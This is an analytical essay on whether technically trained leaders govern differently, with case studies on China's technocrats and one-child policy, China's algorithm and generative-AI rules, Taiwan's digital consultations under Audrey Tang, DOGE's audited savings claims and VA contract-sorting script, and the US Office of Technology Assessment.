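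People also use the word "technocrat" for different groups. At a Brookings event in November 2022, recorded in *Xi's Sweep* (2022), the economist David Dollar said that the congress had pushed out some of China's most talented technocrats. Li, on the same panel, pointed to an unprecedented number of scientists in the new leadership. Both were right, because Dollar meant economic officials such as Liu He and Yi Gang, and Li meant scientists.

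The new technocrats also differ from the old ones in their technical experience. Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* finds that five of the 13 newcomers to the Politburo had backgrounds in military engineering. Four of them had built careers in the nuclear, space or weapons industries, while the fifth left the sector early. The engineers who rose in the 1980s and 1990s had spent much of their lives in Mao's political campaigns and reached power with outdated skills, so the paper describes "technocrat" as a misleading label for many of them. If so, the 1997 Central Committee may have had less working technical knowledge than the 2022 one, even though more of its members were counted as technocrats.

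Fewer of the newcomers are leading scientists. The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top* (2026) reports a study Li co-wrote, which found that members of China's two national academies of science and engineering held 15 Central Committee seats in 2012 and 30 in 2022. Only seven of the 30 were full members of the committee, and none sat in the Politburo.

These figures describe the leadership the party chose in 2022. Only 162 full members attended the committee's meeting in October 2026, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed some of the missing members. In July 2026 the party expelled Ma Xingrui, one of the five military engineers and a former head of the state company that builds China's spacecraft. AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening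 anti-graft drive* (2026) reports that investigators accused him of trading appointments for favours and taking huge sums of money. If the accusations are true, his career supports Dahl's remark that knowledge does not keep rulers honest.

### The engineering state

Dan Wang made these leaders the centre of a wider argument in his 2025 book *Breakneck*. He calls China an "engineering state" that builds fast, and the United States a "lawyerly society" that blocks projects both good and bad. Wang (2025), in *Empire of Engineers*, an extract from the book, gives China credit for several things:

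- Since 1980 it has built highways equal to twice the length of the American system.
- Its high-speed rail network is 20 times as extensive as Japan's.
- It has almost as much solar and wind power as the rest of the world put together.
- It makes between a third and a half of almost any manufactured product.

He also credits the engineering state with cities that work and with spreading material benefits fairly widely.

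Wang argues that the same habits do great harm when leaders apply them to people. He writes that an engineering state sees people "as aggregates, not individuals" and treats social questions as arithmetic. His main examples are the one-child policy and the zero-Covid campaign, which confined millions of people to their homes in 2022. He also blames this outlook for the 2021 crackdowns on property developers and internet companies. Xi wanted talent and money to move from consumer apps to semiconductors and aviation, and the government took years to notice how badly it had frightened entrepreneurs.

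Wang wants the United States to recover its ability to build, but he doesn't recommend copying China. He wants China to gain lawyers, by which he mainly means a way for people to refuse the state's plans for their bodies, speech and minds.

Several of the policies most typical of China as an engineering state came after the years when engineers held the most power, which counts against the view that its leaders' training made it one. Zero-Covid and the 2021 crackdowns came from the Politburo chosen in 2017, which had two technocrats by Li's count and no more than five by any other. The high-speed rail network opened its first major lines in 2008 and grew to about 38,000 kilometres by 2020, while the technocrats' share was falling. Railways take a long time to plan, so the all-engineer Standing Committee of 2002 deserves some of the credit for those lines. But lockdowns don't need long planning,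 and most of the people who ordered them had not had technical careers.

### Song Jian's population model

The one-child policy is even harder to reconcile with the theory, because the party adopted it in 1980, when almost none of China's leaders were engineers. The technical expertise came from outside the leadership, mostly from one man.

Song Jian, a cybernetics specialist trained in the Soviet Union, had designed missile control systems. On a trip to Europe in 1978, he came across research that applied control theory to population. The research drew on the work of the Club of Rome, an international group whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had used a computer model to warn of collapse if population and industry kept growing.

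Song's model tracked the number of people of each age. Every year, those who survive become a year older, and the number of births depends on how many women there are and how many children each has:

births = *b* × the sum, over all ages *i*, of (people aged *i* × share who are women × share of a woman's lifetime births that falls at age *i*)

Here *b* is the average number of children per woman. This is ordinary demography, and the arithmetic was correct. But Song's way of thinking about *b* came from missile science. In control theory, an engineer chooses some quantities, such as the angle of a rocket's fins, so that the rest of the system follows the desired path. Song treated *b* as a quantity that the state could set.

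In 1980 Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan projected that China would have more than 4.2 billion people by 2080. The projection assumed that women would keep having three children each, about the mid-1970s rate, for a hundred years.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on that assumption. If women have three children, an average of about 1.4 will be daughters who grow up to be mothers, so each generation is 1.4 times as large as the one before. A century contains about 3.7 generations, so the population grows to about 3.5 times its original size. China had just under a billion people in 1980, so it would have about 3.4 billion a century later, and because its population was unusually young, it would have grown faster than this at first. If women have 2.3 children instead, each generation is only about 7% larger, and the population grows by a little over a quarter in a century. Song's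 team also projected growth at 2.3 children and got about 2.1 billion people, half as many as in its projection for three.

The higher rate was already out of date. According to Gu and Cai (2011), Chinese women had 5.81 children on average in 1970 and 2.72 in 1978. A campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children had halved the rate before the one-child policy existed. Holding the rate steady for a century also ignores the fall in fertility that usually occurs as countries grow richer and girls stay in school longer. In a Taipei Times (2023) opinion article, a long-standing campaigner against the policy estimates that the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without any limits. That may be too low, but 4.2 billion was never a plausible forecast.

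### How the projections won

Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who spent more than two decades studying Chinese population politics, has given the fullest account of how Song prevailed. Greenhalgh (2003) argued in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, though many Americans assumed that it came from communist ideology.

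Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) explains why Song, a weapons scientist, could settle a question of family policy. Mao's government had crushed demography in the 1950s, so China had few population specialists with any standing. But it had protected its missile scientists, who had powerful computers, the leadership's trust and great confidence in their own abilities. Song had a powerful patron in Qian Xuesen, the father of China's missile programme. After Mao's death the party wanted to base its decisions on science, and computer projections looked scientific. Marketplace (2010), summarising Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child*, reports that the projections "wowed" the audience at key meetings.

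Social scientists at the People's University in Beijing favoured a gentler approach than Song's. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a party school in Shanxi province, warned that a one-child rule would be cruel to rural families and leave the country with too many old people. He proposed letting couples have two children, several years apart. These critics lacked Song's computers and connections, and Song presented his proposal as the only solution.

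Some evidence suggests that Song mattered less than Greenhalgh thinks. In 1979 Chen Yun, one of the most senior leaders, was already calling for one child per couple, and several provinces were rewarding parents who stopped at one. Song's figures may mainly have given scientific backing to a policy that powerful people already wanted. Greenhalgh's finding that Song broke a political logjam is compatible with this, since a logjam implies that some leaders were already pushing for a strict limit.

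On 25 September 1980, the Central Committee published an open letter asking party and Youth League members to have only one child. It set a goal of keeping the population under 1.2 billion, as Dialogue Earth's *Time to drop the one-child policy* recounts, and suggested that a different policy might be possible in 30 years. Compliance soon became compulsory. In 1983, officials carried out more than 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. Because of rural resistance, the party relaxed the rule in 1984 to let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

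In 1985 Liang persuaded the party to let Yicheng county in Shanxi try his two-child plan, and its population then grew more slowly than the country's. One county is limited evidence, but the trial was a better test of a population policy than Song's computer projections, and the party could have held it before 1980. The one-child rule lasted until the end of 2015. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021 and has shrunk since. Officials credit birth control with preventing 400 million births, but demographers disagree over how much of the decline in births would have happened anyway.

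Deng and Chen Yun were career revolutionaries without technical training, but unlike the ignorant politicians of the usual complaint, they did listen to a scientist. They followed an eminent one on a subject outside his field, a hazard Levy calls epistemic trespassing. Two of Goldman's checks would have helped, because Song's record was in missiles and few population specialists supported his solution. But the party had silenced many of the people who could have pointed this out to its leaders.

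An engineer in the Politburo might have asked how the projection changed with *b*, or might simply have admired the mathematics. Either way, whether to force families to comply was a question of values that the model could not settle. The Sling's *On the Optimal Ratio of Engineers to Lawyers* (2025), a review of *Breakneck*, quotes Wang's claim that only the engineering state could have carried out the policy. He attributes this to a bureaucracy large enough to enforce it and a civil society too weak to win legal protection against it, neither of which has much to do with what the leaders had studied.

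### Who wrote the algorithm rules

China issued its first rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news or products a user sees, in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in August and the final text at the turn of the year. The industry, police and market regulation ministries co-signed the final text, which took effect in March 2022.

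The regulator reports to a party commission that Xi chairs. Its head at the time, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, and its first head, Lu Wei, had made his career at the state news agency. Their main job was to control what people could read online. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the rules to the party's alarm in 2017 over Toutiao, a news app that let software instead of editors choose the stories. In 2018 the authorities shut down another app from the same company, ByteDance. Zhang Yiming, the software engineer who founded ByteDance, apologised publicly and promised that technology would serve socialist values.

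Law professors and journalists influenced the rules as well. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, had written about using a register of algorithms to hold platforms to account. A 2020 magazine investigation showed how delivery apps set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The final rules reflect all these concerns:

- Platforms must promote "mainstream" values and must not use algorithms to manipulate trending topics.
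- Users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations.
- Platforms may not use a customer's data to charge them an unreasonably different price.
- Delivery and ride-hailing companies must protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns the jobs.
- Services that can sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator.

Li calculates that technocrats held 17.6% of Central Committee seats in these years, their lowest share since 1982. MacroPolo dates the low point to Hu's second term, between 2007 and 2012, and thinks the recovery had begun by 2021. Even by MacroPolo's figures, about three quarters of the committee were not technocrats. Most of China's leaders therefore had no technical career when the country became one of the first to regulate recommendation algorithms, and the officials in charge had worked in propaganda. The party wanted to control information,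 and it could hire people who understood the software.

The rules also look more lawyerly than Wang's theory predicts. They set out duties, user rights, a registration procedure and modest fines. They belong to a body of law that includes the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which Asia Society describes as the centre of Xi's system for governing technology. The Personal Information Protection Law borrows a good deal from the European GDPR. The system lacks an independent court or regulator that could apply the rules against the party.

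### The rules on generative AI

In November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same regulator and two other ministries issued rules requiring companies to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules on generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request.

The draft made demands that no company could meet. Generated content had to be true and accurate, but a language model produces likely text and has no reliable way to check whether it is true. Providers also had to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence, but developers cannot guarantee that retraining will remove a particular fault. The draft reads like a rule for publishers, roughly the kind of company the regulator was used to supervising.

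Companies, lawyers and researchers criticised the draft. The final version, published in July 2023, came from seven government bodies, including the economic planning and science ministries, which wanted a domestic AI industry. It asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy instead of guaranteeing it, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted models not offered to the public. It kept the ban on content that threatens the party's rule.

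Corrections to the draft came from the consultation and from ministries that had an economic interest in workable rules. The 2022 congress had by then roughly doubled the number of technocrats in the Politburo, but there is no sign that the new members corrected the draft.

Engineers had more influence over the details. In February 2024 a national standards committee published a method for testing whether a model complied. A company must prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for each test, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Turning political safety into a pass mark closely fits Wang's description of the engineering state, but specialists wrote the standard to carry out a decision that party officials had already made.

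### Party control and the provinces

Critics of *Breakneck* make a similar point about China as a whole. *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'* attributes China's speed to its institutions. Local governments can assemble land quickly and borrow from state-backed lenders, courts rarely stop them, and the party rewards officials for growth. The essay also notes that several prominent leaders studied law or economics, and describes Xi's promotion of weapons and space engineers as a turn towards national security.

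On this view, the party chooses its policy first and then chooses people to suit it. The Asia Society paper supports this view. It finds that the party ranks loyalty above skill in promotions and that the military industries supply people who have passed repeated political checks. Dreher and colleagues' study of heads of government and reform has the same selection problem.

China's provinces would be a better test of the effect of technical training than its national leadership, because there are 31 of them under one party. By MacroPolo's count, 25 had a technocrat as party secretary or governor in 2023, up from 11 in 2017. MacroPolo describes how Liaoning's leaders backed the robot maker Siasun, which then produced more patents per yuan of research spending. But one company is weak evidence, especially since Beijing had chosen it as a national champion. Governments elsewhere made similar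 investments with very different results. Hefei rescued the electric car maker NIO in 2020 and later sold shares back to it, while Wuhan lost billions on a chip factory led by a fraudster. Nobody seems to have compared the provinces systematically, and any comparison would have to account for Beijing sending engineers to places where it already planned to invest.

### Lawyers and American growth

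Wang's picture of the United States has drawn as much criticism as his picture of China. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025) calls the choice between engineers and lawyers false, because law is crucial to American capitalism. Investors fund new companies partly because courts will enforce contracts and protect their shares. Wang's own evidence supports this argument, since he describes Xi wiping a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies within months, with no court able to stop him.

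The Sling's review doubts that lawyers stop a country from building. Abraham Lincoln, whose administration began the transcontinental railroad, was a lawyer, and so was Franklin Roosevelt, whom the review calls the greatest builder among American presidents. Six of the first eight presidents were lawyers, but only three of the eight most recent went to law school. Lawyers' share of Congress has also fallen, to a little over a third, so the number of lawyers in office cannot explain any decline in American building. Wang could reply that he means a style of government more than the number of lawyers, and that American law gained many new ways to challenge projects after the 1960s. That is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from people's training to the procedures they work under.

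Both the Project Syndicate article and the Made in China Journal essay point out that Americans heard a similar argument about Japan. In 1979 the sociologist Ezra Vogel published *Japan as Number One*, and for the next decade commentators worried that Americans were suing one another while Japan's best minds solved problems. Then Japan's property and share bubble burst and its growth stalled. The commentators were also wrong about who ran Japan. The trade and finance ministry officials who directed its industrial policy had mostly studied law at the University of Tokyo.

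## Technologists in executive office in Taiwan and the United States

China's engineer leaders spent decades in the party before they reached top office, but Taiwan and the United States brought people from software directly into the executive. In 2016 Taiwan's premier appointed Audrey Tang, a programmer who writes free software, as a minister. In January 2025 President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Its young engineers, many recruited by Elon Musk, soon had access to some of the federal government's most sensitive computer systems.

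### A programmer in the cabinet

Tang left school at 14, started a software business as a teenager and became known for work on the programming language Perl. Tang has no degree, but that career counts as technical training.

In the spring of 2014, students occupied Taiwan's legislature for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Tang and other volunteers from g0v ("gov zero"), a community of programmers who build public alternatives to government websites, set up internet links and broadcast the debates. That winter Jaclyn Tsai, a minister who had been a lawyer at IBM, asked g0v for a way to discuss new laws with the public, and the volunteers built vTaiwan. So a lawyer in office started the project, almost two years before Tang joined the cabinet.

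In October 2016 Tang became a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member who does not run a ministry. Tang worked through a small office of civil servants on loan from other ministries and published transcripts of meetings. In August 2022 Tang became the first head of a new Ministry of Digital Affairs, and left in May 2024. Both successors have been computer scientists.

### How the ride-hailing consultation worked

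Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and signed up private drivers without taxi licences. In 2015 the transport, economic and finance ministries asked vTaiwan to take up the question, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Some later papers date the consultation to 2018, but that can't be right, because the rules that came out of it date from 2016. It went roughly like this:

1. Organisers collected background material, so that participants started from the same facts.
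2. They opened an online discussion on Polis, a program that shows people short statements to agree with, disagree with or pass over. Anyone could add a statement. vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the page for the discussion, asked people to begin with "I feel", keep to one point and not ask questions.
3. Polis sorted the participants into groups that voted alike, and picked out statements with support across the groups.
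4. Officials, Uber, taxi companies and scholars discussed those statements at a meeting that anyone could watch online.
5. The transport ministry responded and wrote the rules.

Polis treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for a pass. It finds the two directions in which the rows differ most, plots everyone on a map and looks for clusters. Later versions of the program then rank statements by multiplying the share of each group that agrees. In an invented example, 1,500 people like Uber and 500 side with taxi drivers:

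| Statement | Uber group agrees | Taxi group agrees | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Uber alone | 95% | 5% | 72.5% | 0.05 |
| Every driver must insure passengers | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple majority vote would rank the first statement highest, but Polis ranks the second highest. A company therefore gains little by sending thousands of loyal customers to vote. But Polis also gives a group of 500 as much influence as a group of 1,500, which is a value judgment.

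More than 4,000 people took part over four weeks, according to *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024). Statements about insurance, licensing and fair treatment of taxis drew support from both sides. *Conversation Networks* (2025) stresses that in-person meetings mattered as much as the software.

In 2016 the transport ministry created a new class of taxi. These cars need not be yellow, passengers book them through an app, and fares can rise at busy times. Drivers still need a professional licence. The rules gave taxi companies much of what made Uber attractive, but did not legalise Uber's own drivers.

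The dispute went on for three more years. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal ride-hailing to NT$25 million, about $780,000. Uber called this a "rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016). The company suspended its service, then returned in 2017 with drivers from car rental firms, and taxi drivers protested again.

In 2019 the transport ministry drafted a regulation to separate rental cars from taxis. That April an Uber executive, Amit Jain, asked Tang for advice about it, and the transcript of their conversation is public on SayIt (2019). The rule still took effect in December (Taipei Times, 2019), and Uber changed its model to work with taxi fleets. The public had helped shape the new kind of taxi, but the legislature and the ministry decided the rest through the usual process.

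### Mask maps

Taiwan began to ration masks on 6 February 2020. Each adult could buy two a week from a pharmacy by showing a health insurance card. A few days earlier Howard Wu, an engineer in the city of Tainan, had made an online map where people reported which convenience stores still had masks. It became so popular that he ran up a bill of about $20,000 for using Google's maps.

Tang took the idea to the premier. The health insurance agency then published every pharmacy's stock and kept updating it, and volunteers used the data to build more than 100 maps, chatbots and voice services. Tang's main contribution was knowing what outside programmers would need and getting an agency to release it within days. A minister with a good technical adviser could have done the same, though probably not as fast.

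Some pharmacists handed out numbered tickets each morning, so the maps showed masks that they had already promised to ticket holders. By Tang's account, the opposition legislator Kao Hung-an, who had managed data analysis at the electronics maker Foxconn, used the published figures to show that some people could not reach a pharmacy in reasonable time by public transport. The health minister asked her to teach his officials how to do better. From March people could also order masks online and collect them at convenience stores.

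The maps saved people from queueing at empty shops. Taiwan had few infections in 2020, but there is no good way to tell whether the maps prevented any, because the country had also closed its borders early.

### Fraudulent adverts

By early 2024 scammers were running social media adverts that used faked images of celebrities to sell bogus investments. In March Tang's ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and invited people to discuss the problem. It chose about 450 volunteers who as a group matched the population in age, sex and region. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, using software from Stanford University that kept time and made sure quiet people got a turn.

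More than 85% backed measures requiring platforms to check who was paying for an advert and to share liability for victims' losses if they failed to check. In July, two months after Tang left office, the legislature passed an anti-fraud act that included both rules.

Inviting participants at random fixed a weakness of vTaiwan, whose participants chose themselves. But the government had already decided to act on fraud, and ministries were working on legislation, so the deliberation probably did more to strengthen ministers' position against the platforms than to supply the idea. After the act passed, Taiwanese people still reported losing billions of Taiwan dollars a month to fraud. Much of it reaches them through phone calls and private messages, which rules on adverts don't cover.

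### What the consultations could not do

Ministers do not have to follow vTaiwan results. When organisers opened the Uber discussion, they promised only to ask the transport ministry for a response and then decide whether to start another stage.

*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that vTaiwan has had more than 200,000 participants since 2014 and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. Those participants are less than 1% of Taiwan's population, and "contributed" could mean adding a single clause or shaping a whole law. The legislature passed hundreds of laws in the same decade. In one early case, participants found common ground on letting shops sell alcohol online, but years later the law still did not allow it. Officials sent fewer issues to vTaiwan after the first few years, even with its best-known advocate in the cabinet.

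Taiwan's programmers used their tools to find out what people could agree on, and politicians decided what to do with the results. The programmers therefore never tested what happens when software replaces political decision-making.

### Who worked for DOGE

Trump created DOGE by executive order on his first day back in office. Musk, who has degrees in physics and economics and runs several technology companies, had suggested it during the campaign and at first promised to cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending.

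The US Digital Service, founded in 2014, recruited engineers for short periods to fix federal websites. Trump's order renamed it the US DOGE Service and added a temporary organisation that would end on 4 July 2026. The order also required every agency to have a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer.

In *DOGE* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, identified 206 people who held DOGE posts in the president's office between January 2025 and January 2026, not counting those who worked only in the agencies. At least 128 of them had left by the end of that period. The best-known engineers were in their twenties. Gavin Kliger had studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley and worked at the data company Databricks. Aram Moghaddassi had studied applied mathematics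 at Berkeley and worked for two of Musk's companies.

DOGE's authority came entirely from executive orders, which directed agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed, and to consult their DOGE teams on contracts and hiring. Formally, the teams advised the agency heads, who made the decisions.

It was unclear even who ran DOGE. Trump said Musk did. The White House told a court that Musk was only an adviser, and later named Amy Gleason acting administrator. Bower (2025), a legal journalist, followed the question through months of hearings.

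### Inside the payment systems

Most federal agencies make their payments through the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. Two DOGE employees there wanted to study how the money flowed and flag foreign aid payments for review. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reconstructed what they could do.

One of them could only watch over the shoulders of bureau staff. The other had his own accounts, which let him view, copy and print data in three systems, and could read the source code of three. From 31 January to 1 February 2025, the bureau also mistakenly let him create, change and delete data in the system that agencies use to submit payments. An administrator made the mistake while interpreting a request that had been amended several times. Officials said he did not log in until after they had corrected the error, and GAO found no sign that he changed anything.

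He did send payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without encrypting it or getting approval. The bureau's software should have blocked the message, but nobody had set it up to do that. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 safeguards that GAO checked. Career officials were therefore partly responsible for the failure. They also had to arrange unusual access within days for people the White House had sent.

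### Social Security and the 150-year-olds

In February 2025 Musk posted a table of Social Security records by age. About 20 million people aged 100 or more were not marked as dead, and some would have been over 150. Musk suggested this might be the biggest fraud in history.

The table came from a list of everyone who has ever received a Social Security number. The number stays on the list after its holder dies, and many people died before the agency recorded deaths electronically, so their entries have no date of death. The payment records are separate. Leland Dudek, the agency's acting head, who had helped DOGE, explained that people in the table were not necessarily receiving benefits.

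The agency's inspector general had already examined these records in 2023. Of 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, about 44,000 were receiving payments. That many could plausibly be alive, since the 2020 census counted about 80,000 Americans aged 100 or over. The agency also stops payments automatically at 115.

Social Security pays about 70 million people, so 20 million dead recipients would be more than a quarter of the total, which should also have raised doubts. An engineer can read a table correctly without knowing what the agency uses it for, and any long-serving official could have explained this table's purpose. Trump repeated the claim to Congress on 4 March, two weeks after Dudek's correction.

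The missing death dates mattered a little, because criminals can use a dead person's number to get work or credit. The agency had decided that correcting the records was not worth several million dollars. In May DOGE announced that about 12 million people listed as 120 or older were now marked as dead. The correction was reasonable, but it saved almost nothing in benefits.

### The script that picked veterans' contracts

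In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, has tens of thousands of them. Sahil Lavingia, the founder of the online sales company Gumroad, joined its DOGE team on 17 March. He had almost 15 years of experience in software but none in health care or government. The next day he finished a first version of a program to sort the contracts, using AI to help write it.

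ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and asked AI and procurement specialists to examine it. The program worked in two passes:

1. A language model read the first 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words, and extracted details such as its number and total value.
2. The model read the same opening pages again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel.

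Lavingia had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. The model's output listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The true values were in a public database, so the program did not need a language model for that step.

The second pass had a more serious fault. Its instructions were to keep contracts that supported "direct patient care", but they did not explain how a hospital works, so the model flagged internet service. It also flagged a contract it had no information about, treating the work as administrative. The contractor actually maintained the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. ProPublica's analysis of the instructions showed that DOGE had corrected earlier errors only where the model had flagged too few contracts.

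The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine for cancer research. The program's influence on those decisions is unclear. Lavingia said that people reviewed every case and that department staff later corrected the contract values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", he told ProPublica. Staff said the process was hurried and that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract.

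Some of that haste came before the AI. In late February, about three weeks before Lavingia arrived, the department announced $2 billion in savings from cancelled contracts and began reversing some of the cancellations the next day, according to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*. The review allowed a month for tens of thousands of contracts, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

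### Claimed savings and audited savings

DOGE claimed total savings of $215 billion on its website, the Wall of Receipts, about a tenth of Musk's original target. It itemised $110 billion of this. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) checked the items against government databases.

| DOGE's claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| $61 billion from 13,476 terminated contracts | Only 43% of the savings came from contracts that agencies had wholly or partly terminated |
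| $49 billion from 15,887 terminated grants | Too little information to check the method behind 96% of the savings |
| $113 million from 264 leases | The listed amounts add up to $53.5 million, and agencies were already ending 108 of the leases before DOGE existed |

Much of the exaggeration came from how DOGE calculated savings. A federal contract has a ceiling, the most that an agency may spend on it, and DOGE counted as savings the difference between the ceiling and the money already committed. This is like cutting up a credit card with a $10,000 limit and a $2,000 balance and claiming to have saved $8,000. DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings when the Air Force lowered the ceiling of one computing contract by $3.75 billion, but the Air Force can raise the ceiling again, and officials thought it might need to.

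GAO examined 21 contracts and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million in committed funds. DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion for two of them, more than 70 times as much. One of the two claims was $1.7 billion for a military health contract that nobody had cancelled or reduced, because DOGE had agreed to keep it. The 21 contracts are too few to represent the whole list, and lower contract ceilings may still prevent some spending.

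The Department of Homeland Security similarly projected $10.5 billion in savings from the contracts it ended in 2025 but had taken back $92 million over eight months, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026).

DOGE had larger effects elsewhere. The civilian federal workforce shrank by about a tenth in 2025, and the administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Brooke Nichols, an epidemiologist at Boston University, estimated that cuts to foreign aid had led to more than 780,000 deaths within a year. Her model had to assume what each lost programme would have achieved. Elected officials should decide how much aid to give, since that is a question of values, but they need a forecast of the deaths to decide well.

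### The courts, and how DOGE ended

Lower courts restrained DOGE several times, and higher courts mostly loosened the restraints. A federal judge barred it from the Treasury's payment systems on 8 February 2025, and another restored access in April with conditions. In March a judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably held power that the Constitution reserves for officials confirmed by the Senate. An appeals court suspended that order ten days later.

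Another Maryland judge blocked DOGE's access to Social Security records. The Supreme Court lifted the block on 6 June while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. The same day, it limited the documents that DOGE had to give a group trying to prove that DOGE was subject to freedom of information law. In January 2026 the government admitted in the Social Security case that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

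Musk left at the end of May 2025 and soon fell out with Trump. The government's personnel office later absorbed most of DOGE's functions, according to MeriTalk, and the temporary organisation closed on schedule in July 2026. Some of its engineers stayed on in permanent posts. Moghaddassi became chief information officer at Social Security, and Kliger became chief data officer at the Defense Department.

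### The case for DOGE

Defenders can point out that federal waste is real. GAO estimated in 2024 that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. The president had campaigned on cutting spending, and he was entitled to send people to examine it. A VA spokesman said that nobody had ever reviewed all of the department's contracts before. The Jackpot's *Just How Much Has DOGE Exaggerated Its Numbers* reports that a White House spokesman said agency staff had "rigorously scrubbed" the savings figures, though GAO's audit makes this hard to believe.

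Lavingia offered a different defence in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A report from inside DOGE* (2025). He wrote that DOGE "had no direct authority", and that agency heads made the real decisions and let DOGE take the blame. This is only partly right, because DOGE staff led layoffs at several agencies before those agencies had political heads, according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025).

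Not all critics of DOGE objected to bringing in engineers. The public policy scholar Don Moynihan wrote in *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government* that before the inauguration he could imagine a good version of DOGE, in which new talent and Musk's influence fixed the government's digital services. Lavingia had similar hopes and built prototypes at the VA, but he never got approval to release anything that would help veterans.

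### What differed besides training

The US Digital Service is a better comparison with DOGE than Taiwan is, because it was the same office in the same government and recruited similar people. Its engineers had worked alongside agency staff for ten years and had helped rebuild the website where veterans apply for benefits. In February 2025, 21 of them resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems. DOGE's new engineers instead had to find things to cut quickly, and a wrongly cancelled contract did not count against them.

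Tang's legal position was also clearer than that of DOGE's leader. Ministers in Taiwan answer questions in the legislature, which passed the law establishing the digital ministry. Congress could not question DOGE's leader in the same way while the White House would not say who that person was.

Tang had worked with officials for two years before taking office and then worked in the same room as civil servants from other ministries, whereas Lavingia had one day. In Michigan Public's *Former DOGE engineer says he was 'surprised'* (2025), Lavingia said he had concluded after less than two months that the government was more efficient than he had expected. If he had learned this before he wrote the program, he might have written a different one.

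DOGE sometimes accepted correction. It fixed an early claim to have saved $8 billion on a contract worth $8 million, according to The Preamble, and it took 415 leases off its list after agencies decided to keep them. Lavingia published his code so that others could improve it, and lost his job after he talked to a magazine about his work. But DOGE did not answer GAO's questions, and its $1.7 billion claim for the military health contract was still on its website in July 2026 (Defense News, 2026). In Taiwan, by contrast, the health minister asked the legislator who criticized his mask distribution to explain how to fix it.

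## The US Congress and its technical staff

Audrey Tang and the DOGE engineers worked for the executive. A legislature that wants its own technical knowledge has to hire it, and from 1972 to 1995 the US Congress did so through the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA's record is mixed, although campaigners for better technology law often treat its closure as the moment when Congress went wrong. One report helped stop a government policy within months, another on a much bigger subject had little visible effect, and many members hardly knew the office existed.

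### How the office worked

Federal spending on research grew quickly in the 1960s, and the committees that oversaw it relied on advice from the agencies that would spend the money. Emilio Daddario, a lawyer and Connecticut Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a newspaper publisher and Ohio Republican, spent years building support for an independent source of advice, as Kate Kohn recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Mosher complained that the agencies' experts left Congress "outmanned and outgunned".

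Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, described the office's rules in Cato Unbound's *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap*, a 2019 online debate. A study usually went like this:

1. A committee asked for it. The chair, the senior minority member or a majority of the committee could make the request, and so could OTA's board or its director. Ordinary members could not.
2. The board decided whether to go ahead. It had six senators and six representatives, and each party held half the seats.
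3. Staff brought in outside specialists, including people who disagreed with one another, and paid contractors for some of the research.
4. Outside reviewers checked the draft.
5. The final report set out several policies Congress could adopt, with the likely results of each, but did not recommend one.

The last step separated factual questions from value questions. A study of acid rain could estimate the cost of each level of pollution control and the number of lakes it would protect, and leave members to decide how much protecting a lake was worth.

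The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. That total includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, which often ran to hundreds of pages. Its last annual budget was $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money.

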